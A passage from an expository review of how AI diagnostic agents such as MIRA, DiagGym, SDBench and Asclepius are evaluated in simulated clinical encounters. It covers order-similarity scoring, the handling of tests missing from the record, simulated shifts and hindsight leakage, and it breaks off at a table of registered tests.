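They also changed the patient's behavior in 80 cases, ten for each condition. In six separate versions, the patient insisted that they were healthy, was very anxious, kept mentioning a friend with cancer, spoke only French, spoke only German, or claimed a different sex from the one in the record. MIRA's accuracy was 94% with the ordinary patient.

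| Change to the patient | Accuracy | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sex | 84% | 9 | 1 |
| Insists on being healthy | 86% | 8 | 2 |
| Friend with cancer | 88% | 7 | 2 |
| French only | 88% | 6 | 1 |
| German only | 89% | 7 | 3 |
| Very anxious | 92% | 4 | 3 |

Accuracy fell in all six versions, and across them MIRA lost 41 correct diagnoses and gained 12. Every version uses the same 80 cases, so the results are not independent. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a test of this size could easily miss a real drop of five or ten points. The researchers' claim to the referees that performance had not degraded is therefore too generous.

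### Comparing the model's orders with the doctors'

A model can reach the right diagnosis after ordering every available scan. A test builder can catch this by comparing the model's orders with those in the record. A single percentage is not enough, because the share of recorded tests that the model ordered tends to rise as it orders more, and the share of its orders that appear in the record tends to rise when it orders only the few tests most likely to be there.

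The Tversky similarity combines both kinds of mismatch in one number. Let *c* be the number of tests that the model and the record share, *m* the number of recorded tests that the model missed, and *e* the number of extra tests that it ordered. Then

S = *c* / (*c* + α*m* + β*e*)

where α is the penalty for a missed test and β the penalty for an extra one. The result is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The Tversky distance is 1 minus the similarity, so a smaller distance means closer agreement.

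Suppose the record contains 10 tests and the model orders 12, of which 8 are in the record. It missed 2 and added 4. With both weights at 0.5, the similarity is 8 / (8 + 1 + 2), or 0.73, and the distance is 0.27.

The weights can determine who ranks higher. For example, a doctor might order only 5 tests for the same patient, all of them in the record. The last column below doubles the penalty for extra tests.

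| Who orders | Shared | Missed | Extra | Similarity, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 | Similarity, α = 0.5 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Doctor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model is closer to the record than the doctor when the weights are equal, but the doctor is closer when extras are penalized more heavily. In the MIRA study, an unrecorded procedure counted twice as much as a missed one, according to Jakob Kather, the paper's corresponding author, who told the referees this in reply to a complaint that the original scoring ignored over-ordering. The score depends on the weights themselves as well as their ratio. The model in the example scores 0.62 with weights of 0.5 and 1, but 0.44 with weights of 1 and 2. Tversky scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same pair of weights.

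#### What MIRA ordered

Ferber and colleagues also used an asymmetric Tversky distance for diagnostic tests, and they reported missed and extra orders separately. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values in the record, compared with 34.6% for the mixed group of physicians and 28.3% for the board-certified group. Each case had about 36 recorded values, and the board-certified physicians typically missed seven more of them than MIRA did. MIRA also ordered slightly more blood values that the record did not contain.

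Part of this difference probably comes from the test setup. Hospital software lets a doctor order a standard panel with one click, but the simulation offered only single values, and a busy physician has little reason to tick 36 boxes. MIRA's planning prompt also contained an instruction, which the physicians did not have to follow, to suggest a comprehensive list of laboratory values, including those an emergency department takes on admission.

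For imaging, by contrast, the board-certified physicians were more likely than MIRA to order the scans in the record. Only the physicians matched it in 46 cases, and only MIRA did in 22. But the physicians also ordered more scans that the record lacked. On these extra scans, MIRA was closer to the record in 130 cases and the physicians in 22, with the rest tied. A referee had worried that MIRA's accuracy depended on expensive tests. The imaging results count against that, since MIRA's surplus was in blood values, which cost little once a nurse has drawn the blood.

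#### Why agreement is not correctness

The results for the board-certified physicians show that the recorded doctor's choices can be an odd standard. In the typical case, the physicians missed about 71% of the recorded blood values. This is probably because much of the record was not needed for the diagnosis, rather than because four experienced specialists were very poor at ordering blood tests. Ferber and colleagues point out that many values in MIMIC-IV come from routine panels, that the choice between ultrasound and CT can depend on which machine is free, and that doctors sometimes act on impressions they never write down. They describe the recorded path as one of several that could lead to the same diagnosis.

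The record in the invented case contains four blood panels and an ultrasound. The model ordered the ultrasound and a CT scan, so it matched one recorded test, missed four and added one. With both weights at 0.5, its similarity is 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.5), or 0.29, although its diagnosis was correct. The model should have ordered pancreatic enzymes, but its score would have been just as low if all four missing panels had been irrelevant.

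Scoring a model by its agreement with the record can also reward a shared mistake. If the treating doctors overlooked a test that the patient needed, a model that also overlooks it scores well, and a model that orders it loses marks. This matters more as models improve, because a model that is better than the recorded doctors will sometimes have to depart from their decisions.

Recorded treatments can also be out of date. The admissions in the MIRA study took place between 2008 and 2019, and standard antibiotics have changed since, so the researchers judged new prescriptions against recent guidelines instead of the original orders. Kather reported that the care patients actually received agreed well with the same guidelines for fluids and painkillers, but less well for antibiotics.

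A guideline is a better standard than a single doctor, but scores against it also need careful interpretation. In 495 judgements on treatment, MIRA followed the guideline in 81% and the board-certified physicians in 50%. Much of the gap was in painkillers. For appendicitis, MIRA prescribed a suitable one in 92% of cases and the physicians in 24%. The physicians probably treated the case as a diagnostic exercise and assumed a colleague on the ward would handle routine orders, since they would be unlikely to leave three in four patients with appendicitis in pain. The gap was much smaller for treatments that a doctor would be unlikely to postpone. For pulmonary embolism, 97% of MIRA's prescriptions and 87% of the physicians' included an appropriate blood thinner.

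### What the referees disputed

*Nature* published the referees' reports on MIRA and the replies, which ran to four rounds. The referees' main objections concerned the scoring of medication, the physicians in the comparison, the selection of cases and the answer "N/A". The system was originally called AIDOC, but the name was changed after a referee noticed that a radiology company already used it.

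#### Medication

The first manuscript reported that MIRA had correctly listed 94.6% of the medicines patients took at home, compared with 5.1% for physicians. But doctors in an emergency department often write "continue home medications" and leave the full list to someone else. The scoring gave no credit for this, while MIRA had been prompted to enter every drug. The referee concluded that the gap reflected MIRA following its prompt, not clinical skill.

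The revised analysis counted the phrase as a full match. The physicians still scored far lower than MIRA, at 12.5% for the board-certified group and 18.1% for the mixed group against MIRA's 95.2%, because most of them had entered neither the phrase nor the list. The referee also asked how many wrong drugs each side had added, and the answer was very few. After a reviewer set aside new drugs that were appropriate for the patient's current condition, 99.6% of the home medicines that MIRA listed were in the record, as were 98.9% of those that the board-certified physicians listed.

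The more important change was in the interpretation. Kather agreed that the task measured complete documentation, and the published supplement warns against reading it as proof that AI is clinically superior. It also cites a study in which emergency doctors spent a median of only 2.2 minutes per hour reconciling medication. These changes settle the objection, and the result now supports a modest use in which software drafts the medication list and a clinician checks it.

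#### The physicians

The original comparison included only the group of four residents and two specialists. All three main referees found this too weak to support a claim about "human physicians", and one asked for board-certified specialists in emergency medicine. Kather replied that Germany has no such certification and that residents provide most of the emergency care there, supervised by specialists from fields such as internal medicine and surgery. He then recruited the four board-certified physicians and repeated the comparison. The new group did better than the first but still worse than MIRA.

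This answers the complaint about seniority, but not another referee's point that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Kather replied that MIRA was limited to 20 conversational turns, while the physicians had no limit. That is a real disadvantage for MIRA, but the physicians had to type every question and tick every blood value separately, without seeing or touching a patient. A survey could have shown how far they thought the simulation was from their usual work. The referee who wanted emergency specialists had also asked for one, but Kather declined because too much time had passed for the participants to remember their impressions reliably.

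The wording of the claims changed only partly after a referee suggested that the abstract of *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* say MIRA outperformed "a cohort of six physicians in a simulated EHR environment" (EHR stands for electronic health record). The published abstract specifies simulations and calls for prospective studies in real care, but it says that MIRA "outperformed physicians in diagnostic accuracy" without mentioning that there were only six.

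#### The selection of cases

One referee objected that ambiguity is normal in emergency medicine, yet the researchers had removed patients with an ambiguous diagnosis. Kather denied that they had done so. Physicians had reviewed 600 candidate cases and excluded only 26, because the records lacked evidence that either MIRA or a physician would need for a sound diagnosis. Some patients with pneumonia, for instance, had been X-rayed at another hospital, and the image never entered the database. The published version includes a flowchart of the selection.

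That explanation is convincing for the 26 cases, but an earlier selection step is more troubling. Patients were included only if their diagnoses in the emergency department and at discharge matched. The researchers deliberately excluded patients admitted under a completely different working diagnosis, because the early evidence might not have been enough to identify the illness. But this rule also removes patients whose emergency doctors had the evidence and misread it, who would benefit most from a second opinion. MIRA's accuracy of 88.9% therefore applies to patients whose doctors were broadly right from the start.

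In a later check, a physician with emergency experience reviewed all the early information for 90 of the cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. This supports the reference diagnoses. It also suggests that the cases were fairly clear once someone had all the results, and that most of the difficulty was in obtaining them.

The referees also noted that every patient had been admitted, so MIRA never had to decide whether someone could go home. MIMIC-IV has too little detail on people discharged directly from the emergency department to test this, so the researchers built 80 new cases by varying 20 patient templates, half of them with pneumonia and half with pulmonary embolism. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed. It also admitted 9 of the 42 who could safely have gone home, including 6 of the 20 with pulmonary embolism. These constructed cases answer the objection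 for only two conditions.

The study is still limited by its original cases, which all come from one hospital in Boston. Kather declined a request to run several thousand more, saying that 574 was already more than similar studies had used. The paper also now includes a warning that GPT-4o may have been trained on MIMIC-IV.

#### A patient who tells the story too well

In the second round of review, a referee pointed out that the patient agent could act as a "perfect historian" and describe its symptoms more clearly than a sick person would. The agent's knowledge comes from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote as an orderly account after the fact. Adding more cases would not solve this problem.

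Kather answered that the agent sees only the history section and reveals it piece by piece. The researchers also labelled 1,344 patient statements from 80 conversations by whether they helped with the final diagnosis. In most conditions the useful statements were spread through the interview and generally made up less than half of the total. This shows that the agent does not recite the answer at the start. It is weaker evidence against the referee's concern, because a patient can spread the facts out and still state each one with unusual clarity. Kather's better argument was that the physicians talked to the same agent, so a clear history would have helped both sides. This supports the comparison with physicians, but a clear history could still have inflated the figure of 88.9%. The referee accepted the reply but noted that only a study with real patients could remove the limitation.

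#### "N/A" for tests never done

The first referee listed the answer "N/A" among the unrealistic features of the simulation. A doctor who orders an available test normally gets a result, whether or not a colleague would have ordered it. The referee proposed that a human clinician act as the record system and supply realistic results, delays and shortages.

Kather defended "N/A" as a safety measure. To invent a plausible result, a language model would have to account for the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and some patients in the set took more than 30 drugs. An error in one invented value could mislead MIRA in every later step. He also compared the missing result to a broken laboratory machine or a spoiled blood sample, which doctors have to work around.

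The argument about invented values is strong, and other ways of handling such requests have drawbacks too. The comparison with a broken machine is weaker. A machine breaks regardless of who the patient is, but a test is missing from the record because the treating doctors saw no need for it or never thought of it. "N/A" therefore appears exactly when the model's judgement differs from theirs. If MIRA requests a better test than the doctors chose, it gets no useful result, and if it requests a worse one, it avoids the misleading finding that might have followed. Kather left the experiment involving a human clinician to future work, and the published system still returns "N/A".

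## Questions and tests that the record cannot answer

A recorded encounter shows what followed from the choices the patient and clinicians made, but a closed-loop test requires knowing what would have followed from other choices. The man in the invented case had an ultrasound but no CT scan, so his file does not show what a CT scan would have found. Extracting information from the file more carefully would not help, because the scan was never done.

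### How often a test leaves the record

If each request has a 90% chance of being on record, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* requests are on record is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten requests and 12% for twenty. Even at 99% per request, nearly one in five twenty-request encounters would include at least one request that is not on record.

Real requests are not independent. A model investigating a disease the doctors never considered will order several tests, and probably none of them will be in the file. This clustering leaves more encounters with no missing answers than the formula predicts. But it also concentrates the gaps in the most interesting encounters, where the model's line of investigation differs from the doctors'.

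The few measured rates of missing answers are much higher than one in ten. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) built an evaluation from 1,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV by patients with abdominal pain. They sorted the possible medical tests into 12 groups, such as urinalysis, ultrasound and CT, and had a small language model request all 12, in the order it chose, for 367 of the patients. At each step, between 62% and 79% of the patients had no recorded result for the test the model requested. The average patient had results for fewer than four of the 12 groups, and 86.6% of patients had no CT result.

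Part of this shortage probably arose because Wu and Rus took the results from passages in discharge notes. About 45% of the 367 patients had appendicitis, diverticulitis or a blocked bowel, which American emergency doctors usually confirm with a CT scan. Many of the missing scans probably took place, but their results are missing from the extracted text.

Models also ask the patient about things that the record doesn't cover. In *GraphMed-LT*, Meng, Meng and colleagues (2026) turned short written cases, many of them exam questions, into conversations. Even for their best system, the file contained answers to only 60% to 63% of the questions it asked.

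The environment must still reply when the record has no answer, and test builders use four main policies. The table applies each policy to two requests from the invented case: the CT scan, and the question of whether the pain comes on when he climbs stairs.

| Policy | Reply to the CT order | Reply to the question about stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the answer is unavailable | "No result is available." | "I'm not sure." |
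| Deny | "The scan is normal." | "No, it doesn't." |
| Invent a consistent answer and remember it | A made-up report of an inflamed gallbladder | "No, only after I eat." |
| Generate a result with a world model | A report based on patterns in other patients' records | None, if the model generates only test results |

### Saying that the answer is unavailable

The patient agent in GraphMed-LT answers only from the file. When the file contains nothing relevant, the agent uses a fixed sentence to tell the model that the patient cannot answer and to ask it not to repeat the question. MIRA applies the same policy to tests by replying "N/A". A major advantage of this policy is that no false finding enters the encounter.

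Telling a diagnostician that a detail is missing from the record can itself give information about the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from pilot studies for SDBench, a test based on published hospital case conferences. Physicians and language models often asked for details that the published cases lacked. The reply "Not Available" suggested that their questions were not leading toward the diagnosis, and it discouraged medically sound lines of reasoning.

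Wu and Rus fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the diagnosis from which tests had results, without using the results themselves. Its average AUROC was 0.597. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pattern of missing tests therefore contains a little information about the diagnosis. A tested model could exploit this, for example by taking a missing ultrasound as a sign that nobody suspected a gallbladder problem.

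The policy can also distort the scoring. Meng and colleagues treat the share of answerable questions as a measure of quality, and their system beat the next best by four to five percentage points. But a question is answerable only if whoever wrote the case happened to include the answer. A sensible question, such as asking a 61-year-old man whether climbing stairs brings on his pain, counts against the system if the case doesn't mention it.

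A long run of empty replies may also make models less accurate. The model that Wu and Rus used misdiagnosed 28.3% of patients from the history and triage data alone, 27.5% after one request and 34.3% after all 12. Empty replies could explain the increase, but the evidence for this is weak. The final error rate was 34.6% in patients without a CT result and 32.7% in patients with one, and for the liver panel it was higher in patients who had a result. The model has only 7 billion parameters, so its accuracy may have fallen because the text grew longer.

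Wu and Rus avoided part of the problem by studying the narrower question of when a model should stop testing and commit to a diagnosis. They stored one full run of 12 requests for each patient and applied every stopping rule to that run. A rule could end the run early or pass the case to a human but could not change which test came next, so the gaps in the record were the same for every rule.

One of Wu and Rus's stopping rules estimates the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong. Using this rule, the model diagnosed 78.8% of the patients and got 16.9% of those wrong. Using its own stopping signal and a rule for passing on uncertain cases, it diagnosed 77.4% and got 23.2% of those wrong. Wu and Rus call these results exploratory because they had seen the answers for these patients during development. They also warn that their benchmark is not a causal simulator, so it can be used to compare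 stopping rules but not to show what would have happened if the model had chosen different tests.

### Denying what nobody wrote down

*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a patient agent that answers "no" whenever the clinical note lacks the answer. The agents in MIRA and in the study by Rashidian and colleagues follow the same rule. The rule keeps the conversation moving, and "no" is often right because doctors tend to write down striking symptoms and leave out unremarkable ones.

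How often it is wrong depends on the symptom. Suppose 40% of patients have a symptom, and doctors write it down for half of those who have it. Of 100 patients, 40 have the symptom and 20 of them have it in their notes. If doctors never note its absence, the other 80 files don't mention it, and 20 of those 80 patients have it. A default "no" is therefore false in 25% of the unrecorded cases. More generally, if a share *p* of patients have the symptom and doctors record it in a share *r* of those patients, the default is false in this share of the unrecorded cases:

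*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

If only 2% of patients have a symptom and doctors' recording habits are the same, the default is false in about 1% of the files that omit the symptom. The policy is therefore fairly safe for a rare symptom such as a seizure, but not for tiredness. It becomes less safe when doctors also record absences. If doctors in the first example had also recorded half of the absences, only 50 files would omit the symptom, and the default would be false in 20 of them, or 40%.

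A false denial can do more damage than a missing answer. Suppose a disease and its main alternative each have a probability of 50%, and a symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people with the alternative. A truthful "yes" would raise the probability of the disease to 80%. A false "no" lowers it to 20%, whereas "I'm not sure" would have left it at 50%.

ProbMedTOD does this kind of arithmetic explicitly. It pairs a small language model with a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Each denied symptom lowers the probability of the diseases that usually cause it, so a false denial directly affects the diagnosis.

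Saley and colleagues also tried a noisier patient. When the note lacks an answer, this version picks at random among giving a plausible answer that fits the diagnosis, saying that the information is unavailable, and expressing uncertainty. Scores fell overall, even though some of these replies pointed toward the correct disease. The Bayesian network also helped less, raising small models' mean reciprocal rank by 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 with the standard patient. This measure gives a model 1 for listing the correct diagnosis first, 1/2 for listing it second, and so on. Part of the network's original benefit therefore probably depended on a patient who always gives a firm answer.

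Giving a negative answer when the record has none works even less well for scans than for symptoms. In the invented case, a CT scan reported as normal would contradict the ultrasound, which showed a thickened gallbladder wall with fluid around it.

### Inventing an answer and remembering it

A patient agent can instead make up an answer that fits the rest of the case. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test called Med-Inquire, but only for questions to the patient. When the file lacks an answer, the patient agent gives a medically reasonable one that agrees with the true diagnosis and with everything it has already said. A separate examination agent handles tests and replies "not available" when the file has no result. In the invented case, the patient agent would answer the question about stairs, but the examination agent would return no CT result.

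SDBench also includes invented test results. Microsoft AI built it from 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, and used it to evaluate its own diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Each encounter begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The tested model then sends questions and test orders to a gatekeeper, a prompted language model that has the whole case file and releases findings only when asked.

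#### The gatekeeper's rules

The gatekeeper runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows rules that physicians devised. Its file includes the final diagnosis. It answers questions about the history and examination in clinical language, but gives no opinion on the diagnosis and does not interpret results. It withholds scans until the diagnostic model orders them, and it declines vague requests, so the model has to order a complete blood count instead of "blood work". It reveals a finding specific enough to settle the diagnosis only when the model orders the exact test that would show it.

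After the pilot studies, Nori and colleagues replaced "Not Available" with realistic synthetic findings. The gatekeeper writes these to match the rest of the case, and they are not marked as synthetic. If the man in the invented case were an SDBench patient, the CT order would probably produce a report of a swollen gallbladder with a thickened wall.

A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some from the case files and some invented. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings given too early. They flagged eight replies, or 1.6%, but after discussion concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. Physicians who took the test made about 14 requests per case. If flagged replies occurred independently at the 1.6% rate, roughly one case in five would contain at least one.

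The physicians could judge whether an invented result was appropriate, but not whether it was correct. Because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it writes a result, that result may point to the disease more clearly than a real test would.

Invented results also tend to make the recorded diagnosis harder to challenge. Suppose the man with gallstones had also been having a small heart attack, which his doctors missed. A tested model might suspect this and order troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. The gatekeeper would probably return a normal value, since the file contains no sign of a heart attack. The model would drop a correct suspicion because of an invented result.

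Storing an invented answer doesn't make it more accurate. If the agent invents a normal troponin result early on, it has to keep every later finding consistent with a healthy heart.

### Generating a result from other patients' records

A gatekeeper draws on a general language model's medical knowledge. A world model instead learns from many patient records to generate likely results for tests the patient never had. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one called DiagGym in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*. They argue that gaps in real records would repeatedly interrupt any closed-loop evaluation that relied on those records alone.

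#### How DiagGym learns

Qiu and colleagues trained DiagGym on 114,239 records from MIMIC-IV, covering 4,897 diseases. On average, each patient had 26 laboratory tests, two microbiology tests and one scan. The researchers ordered each patient's tests chronologically and kept the earliest result of any repeated test. They excluded patients whose final diagnosis already appeared in their history.

For each test in a record, DiagGym receives the patient's profile, all the earlier results and the name of the next test. The profile contains the complaint, the medical history and the final diagnosis. DiagGym then has to predict the text of the recorded result, including any numbers. Training reduces the following quantity, added up over the tests in each record:

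−log P(result | next test, earlier results, profile)

The quantity gets smaller as the probability DiagGym gives the recorded result rises. After training, DiagGym can respond to any test request by generating text in the same way. For the invented case, it would receive the diagnosis of cholecystitis, the fever, the tenderness and the request for a CT scan, and write a radiology report.

#### How its results were checked

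The main check used 863 patients, each with a different disease. In one test, DiagGym received the real earlier results and predicted the next one, and GPT-4o scored the prediction's similarity to the recorded result from 0 to 5. DiagGym averaged 3.57, against 2.58 for DeepSeek-v3, a general model about a hundred times its size. In another, DiagGym predicted a series of results using its own earlier predictions in place of the real results. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of these series to be free of contradictions, against 88.8% for DeepSeek-v3.

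Three physicians then rated a sample of 100 cases. They judged 95% of DiagGym's series coherent by majority vote, but only 54% of DeepSeek-v3's. GPT-4o had apparently rated DeepSeek-v3's series too highly, so the physicians' ratings are the better evidence for DiagGym. A general model with a simple prompt therefore seems to be a poor substitute for one trained on records.

The similarity scores, however, cover only tests that the patients had. DiagGym is meant to supply results for the tests they did not have, and those results may differ systematically. Suppose doctors order lipase, a pancreatic enzyme test, mainly when a patient's pain seems pancreatic, and judge this partly from impressions they never write down. Among patients with similar charts, lipase will then be raised more often in tested patients than in untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients would generate too many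 raised results for the others.

Giving DiagGym the final diagnosis reduces this bias, because the model is unlikely to generate signs of pancreatitis for a patient whose profile lists only cholecystitis. But if the recorded diagnosis is wrong, the generated results will tend to support it, as with the SDBench gatekeeper. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DiagGym predicts text and does not simulate how a disease works. DiagGym was also trained mostly on emergency and intensive care patients, so its results may be less reliable for others.

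DiagGym's main purpose is to train a second model, DiagAgent, which learns by trial and error which tests to order. When Qiu and colleagues gave DiagAgent the recorded results for 750 MIMIC-IV cases, it made the right diagnosis in 87.9% of them. When it had to choose its own tests and DiagGym supplied the results, it was right in about 63%. The drop may be due to poor test choices by DiagAgent, misleading results from DiagGym, or both, and this comparison cannot show which.

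### Testing the choice of policy

Nobody can check any of the four policies against the missing results. A test builder can still record which replies came from the file, report the share that did not, and run the same cases under two policies. If one model beats another both when the environment reports missing results as unavailable and when it invents them, the policy is unlikely to explain the difference. Saley and colleagues ran this sort of check with a noisy patient and found that the Bayesian network still helped small models, but the results for larger ones were mixed.

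### Time and treatment

Even if every request were answered perfectly, the patient's condition would not change with time or treatment. In the invented case, the man's temperature is 38.1 °C whether the model examines him immediately or after 20 questions. His fever doesn't fall if the model prescribes antibiotics, and he doesn't get worse if it doesn't. The record shows only how he fared with the treatment he received, at the time he received it.

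*A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simulator in which each decision changes what happens next. A "patient engine" simulates the illness and its response to treatment, while a "hospital engine" tracks beds, staff and equipment. A slow workup can then harm the patient, and an excessive one can occupy a scanner that someone else needs. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes a similar system, Organ-Agents, which models the body's interacting organ systems so that clinicians can explore the effects of decisions such as delaying a treatment.

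#### How the simulated shift works

*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the working version of the Clinical Environment Simulator. Each turn lasts five simulated minutes, and a six-hour shift has 72 turns. Twelve patients arrive at different times at an emergency department with four beds, six nurses and one physician, played by the model being tested. The patients come from de-identified records of emergency visits. Each has a diagnosis, a list of critical actions and, in the more serious cases, a hidden deadline.

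Patients with minor problems never deteriorate. The simulator picks a random deadline between 90 and 120 minutes for moderately ill patients, and between 30 and 60 minutes for severely ill ones. If the model has not completed the critical actions by then, the patient's vital signs begin to worsen. Once it completes them, the patient starts to recover. A severely ill patient can collapse, which occupies the physician for another 20 to 30 minutes while everyone else waits.

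Suppose the simulator classed the man with cholecystitis as moderately ill and set his deadline at 100 minutes. Taking a history and examining him would use ten minutes of the physician's time. A basic blood panel would take 30 minutes to come back, and a bedside ultrasound would take five minutes. The model could easily finish in time if he were the only patient. If it left him until the others were settled, his pulse and temperature might start to rise before he got any antibiotics.

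These rules make delay matter, but the recorded visits don't show when an untreated patient would have deteriorated. The deadlines depend on broad severity categories, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the changing vital signs and test results. Some timings are also generous, such as antibiotics taking effect after 15 to 30 minutes when a real infection usually takes many hours or days to respond. The simulator is therefore better suited to comparing how models handle a busy shift than to predicting how many patients they would harm.

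#### What happened to the patients

Yuan and colleagues tested five systems over ten shifts, with 120 patients in all. Three were general-purpose agents with few instructions. The fourth, the baseline framework, was Claude Code running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with clinical tools and a handwritten operating manual. The fifth, Asclepius, added a library of treatment guidance, three assistant agents and a manual that another agent rewrote between shifts. GPT-4.1 scored every patient's care from 1 to 5. "Disposition" is the decision to discharge, admit or transfer the patient.

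| System | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Baseline framework | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

A test that ended at the diagnosis would have missed two problems with the baseline framework. The framework usually identified the illness but often failed to treat it fully. Among the patients it diagnosed correctly, 19% received no treatment specific to their disease. The share of patients it sent onward after ordering at most one treatment also rose, from 16% in the first two hours of the shift to 57% in the last two.

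One patient had atrial flutter, an abnormal heart rhythm, with a dangerously fast pulse. Both the baseline framework and Asclepius recognized it. The baseline framework gave heparin and fluids but nothing to slow the heart, and the patient's pulse rose from 135 to 153 while blood oxygen fell from 95% to 86%. Asclepius added a drug to control the heart rate, and the patient improved. In a fixed replay, the patient's vital signs would have been the same under either treatment.

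Asclepius's improvement in critical actions is fairly well supported within the simulator. Six of the ten shifts had been used to develop its manual, but on the other four, with 48 patients, it scored 0.63 points higher than the baseline framework (p = 0.024). The gain in timeliness on those four shifts was not statistically significant. Because GPT-4.1 both simulated the patients and graded their care, Yuan and colleagues had four other models regrade the care of all 120 patients, and each found a similar gain in critical actions. However, they ran each system only once per shift, so they could not measure how much its performance varies between runs on the same patients.

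## How the known diagnosis leaks into the test

The gatekeeper in SDBench and the world model DiagGym both receive the patient's final diagnosis before they generate a missing result. In many tests, the opening scene comes from a discharge summary written by a doctor who also knew the diagnosis. Both the generated results and the summary can cause hindsight leakage, in which the tested model receives information that exists only because the diagnosis later became known.

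### Two openings for the same patient

A doctor writing a discharge summary tends to keep the details that explain the diagnosis and drop the ones that led nowhere. This helps the next doctor, but it makes the summary a poor source for an opening scene, because nobody could have made the same selection when the patient arrived. The man in the invented case could enter the test in either of these ways:

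| Source | Opening |
|---|---|
| Triage note | Man, 61. Upper abdominal pain. Temperature 38.1 °C, pulse 98. Takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. |
| Discharge summary | A 61-year-old man had 14 hours of pain below the right ribs, spreading to the right shoulder blade. It began two hours after a fatty meal. He vomited twice and felt shivery overnight. He had two shorter attacks in the past three months. |

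Neither opening mentions the gallbladder. The triage note would also fit pancreatitis, an ulcer or a heart attack, but the discharge version is close to a textbook description of gallbladder disease. The discharge version leaves out how much he drinks, which matters mainly to someone still considering pancreatitis.

The man could have reported all of this on arrival if asked. The text alone doesn't show which details he volunteered and which the doctor selected afterwards. Either way, the opening is a problem in a closed-loop test because it gives the model six of the nine history facts before the first question.

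### An audit of three channels

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measures how much difference such choices make. The study used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, covering the 50 most frequent diagnosis groups apart from injuries and mental disorders. Its method, HindAudit, separates three channels through which hindsight can enter: the final diagnosis given to the simulator that generates test results, the discharge history given to that simulator, and the case text the tested model reads.

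To study the case text, they prepared four versions of each of the 1,053 cases. The shortest gave only the patient's sex and complaint. The presentation-time version added the triage measurements, past illnesses, allergies and family history. The third was a summary written by a language model, which followed DiagGym's published instructions to include only what was known before the patient reached the hospital. The fourth was the history section of the discharge summary. Four open language models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and Microsoft's Phi-4, read each version and ranked the 50 diagnosis groups. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models ranked the right group first, compared with 2% for random guessing.

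| What the models read | Original text | Diagnosis names deleted | Repeat with 1,091 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Presentation-time version | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

Accuracy was about 14 points higher with the summaries than with the presentation-time version, and about 20 points higher with the discharge histories. Deleting the names of diagnoses made every version harder but left both gaps almost unchanged.

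#### Why removing the name is not enough

Test builders usually guard against leakage by searching the text for the diagnosis. *VeriDx* (2026), for example, describes a check in which a language model decides whether the opening directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and the software removes the phrase if it does. Both openings for the man with cholecystitis would pass this check because neither directly states his diagnosis.

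Zhu and colleagues applied a similar filter to their summaries. It rejected 34.6% of them for stating the diagnosis, yet 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. A simple classifier that counts words relied heavily on subtler clues, such as "melena" (black, tarry stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for a blocked bowel. When Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis names and all words about investigations, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history, the classifier still identified the right group for 49.9% of the summaries. With only the complaint, it identified the right group for 35.8%.

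The way an auditor hides the names also affects the classifier's accuracy. Replacing each name with a placeholder raised it from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders revealed something about the disease. Deleting the names avoided this.

#### How much of the gap is hindsight

The gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV has no note written by the emergency doctor at the time, so the presentation-time version lacks the patient's account of the current illness. Much of what the summaries add could be history that a doctor would have obtained in the first few minutes. With notes saved at each stage of the visit, like those in the emergency-department study in *Science*, researchers could separate that history from hindsight.

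Writing style explains little of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues had the presentation-time version rewritten as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Prompt wording mattered more. With a different prompt, one model's advantage from summaries fell from 14.9 points to 10.0, and its advantage from discharge histories from 20.7 to 7.1. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

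### Registered and exploratory results

Zhu and colleagues originally expected to find leakage in the simulators. They registered each of seven tests in advance, recording the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for success in a timestamped protocol. The first six tests failed. They are listed here in the order the researchers ran them, and "predictive" refers to how well a classifier could identify the diagnosis from the results.

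| Registered question | Result | Rule met? |
|---|---|---|
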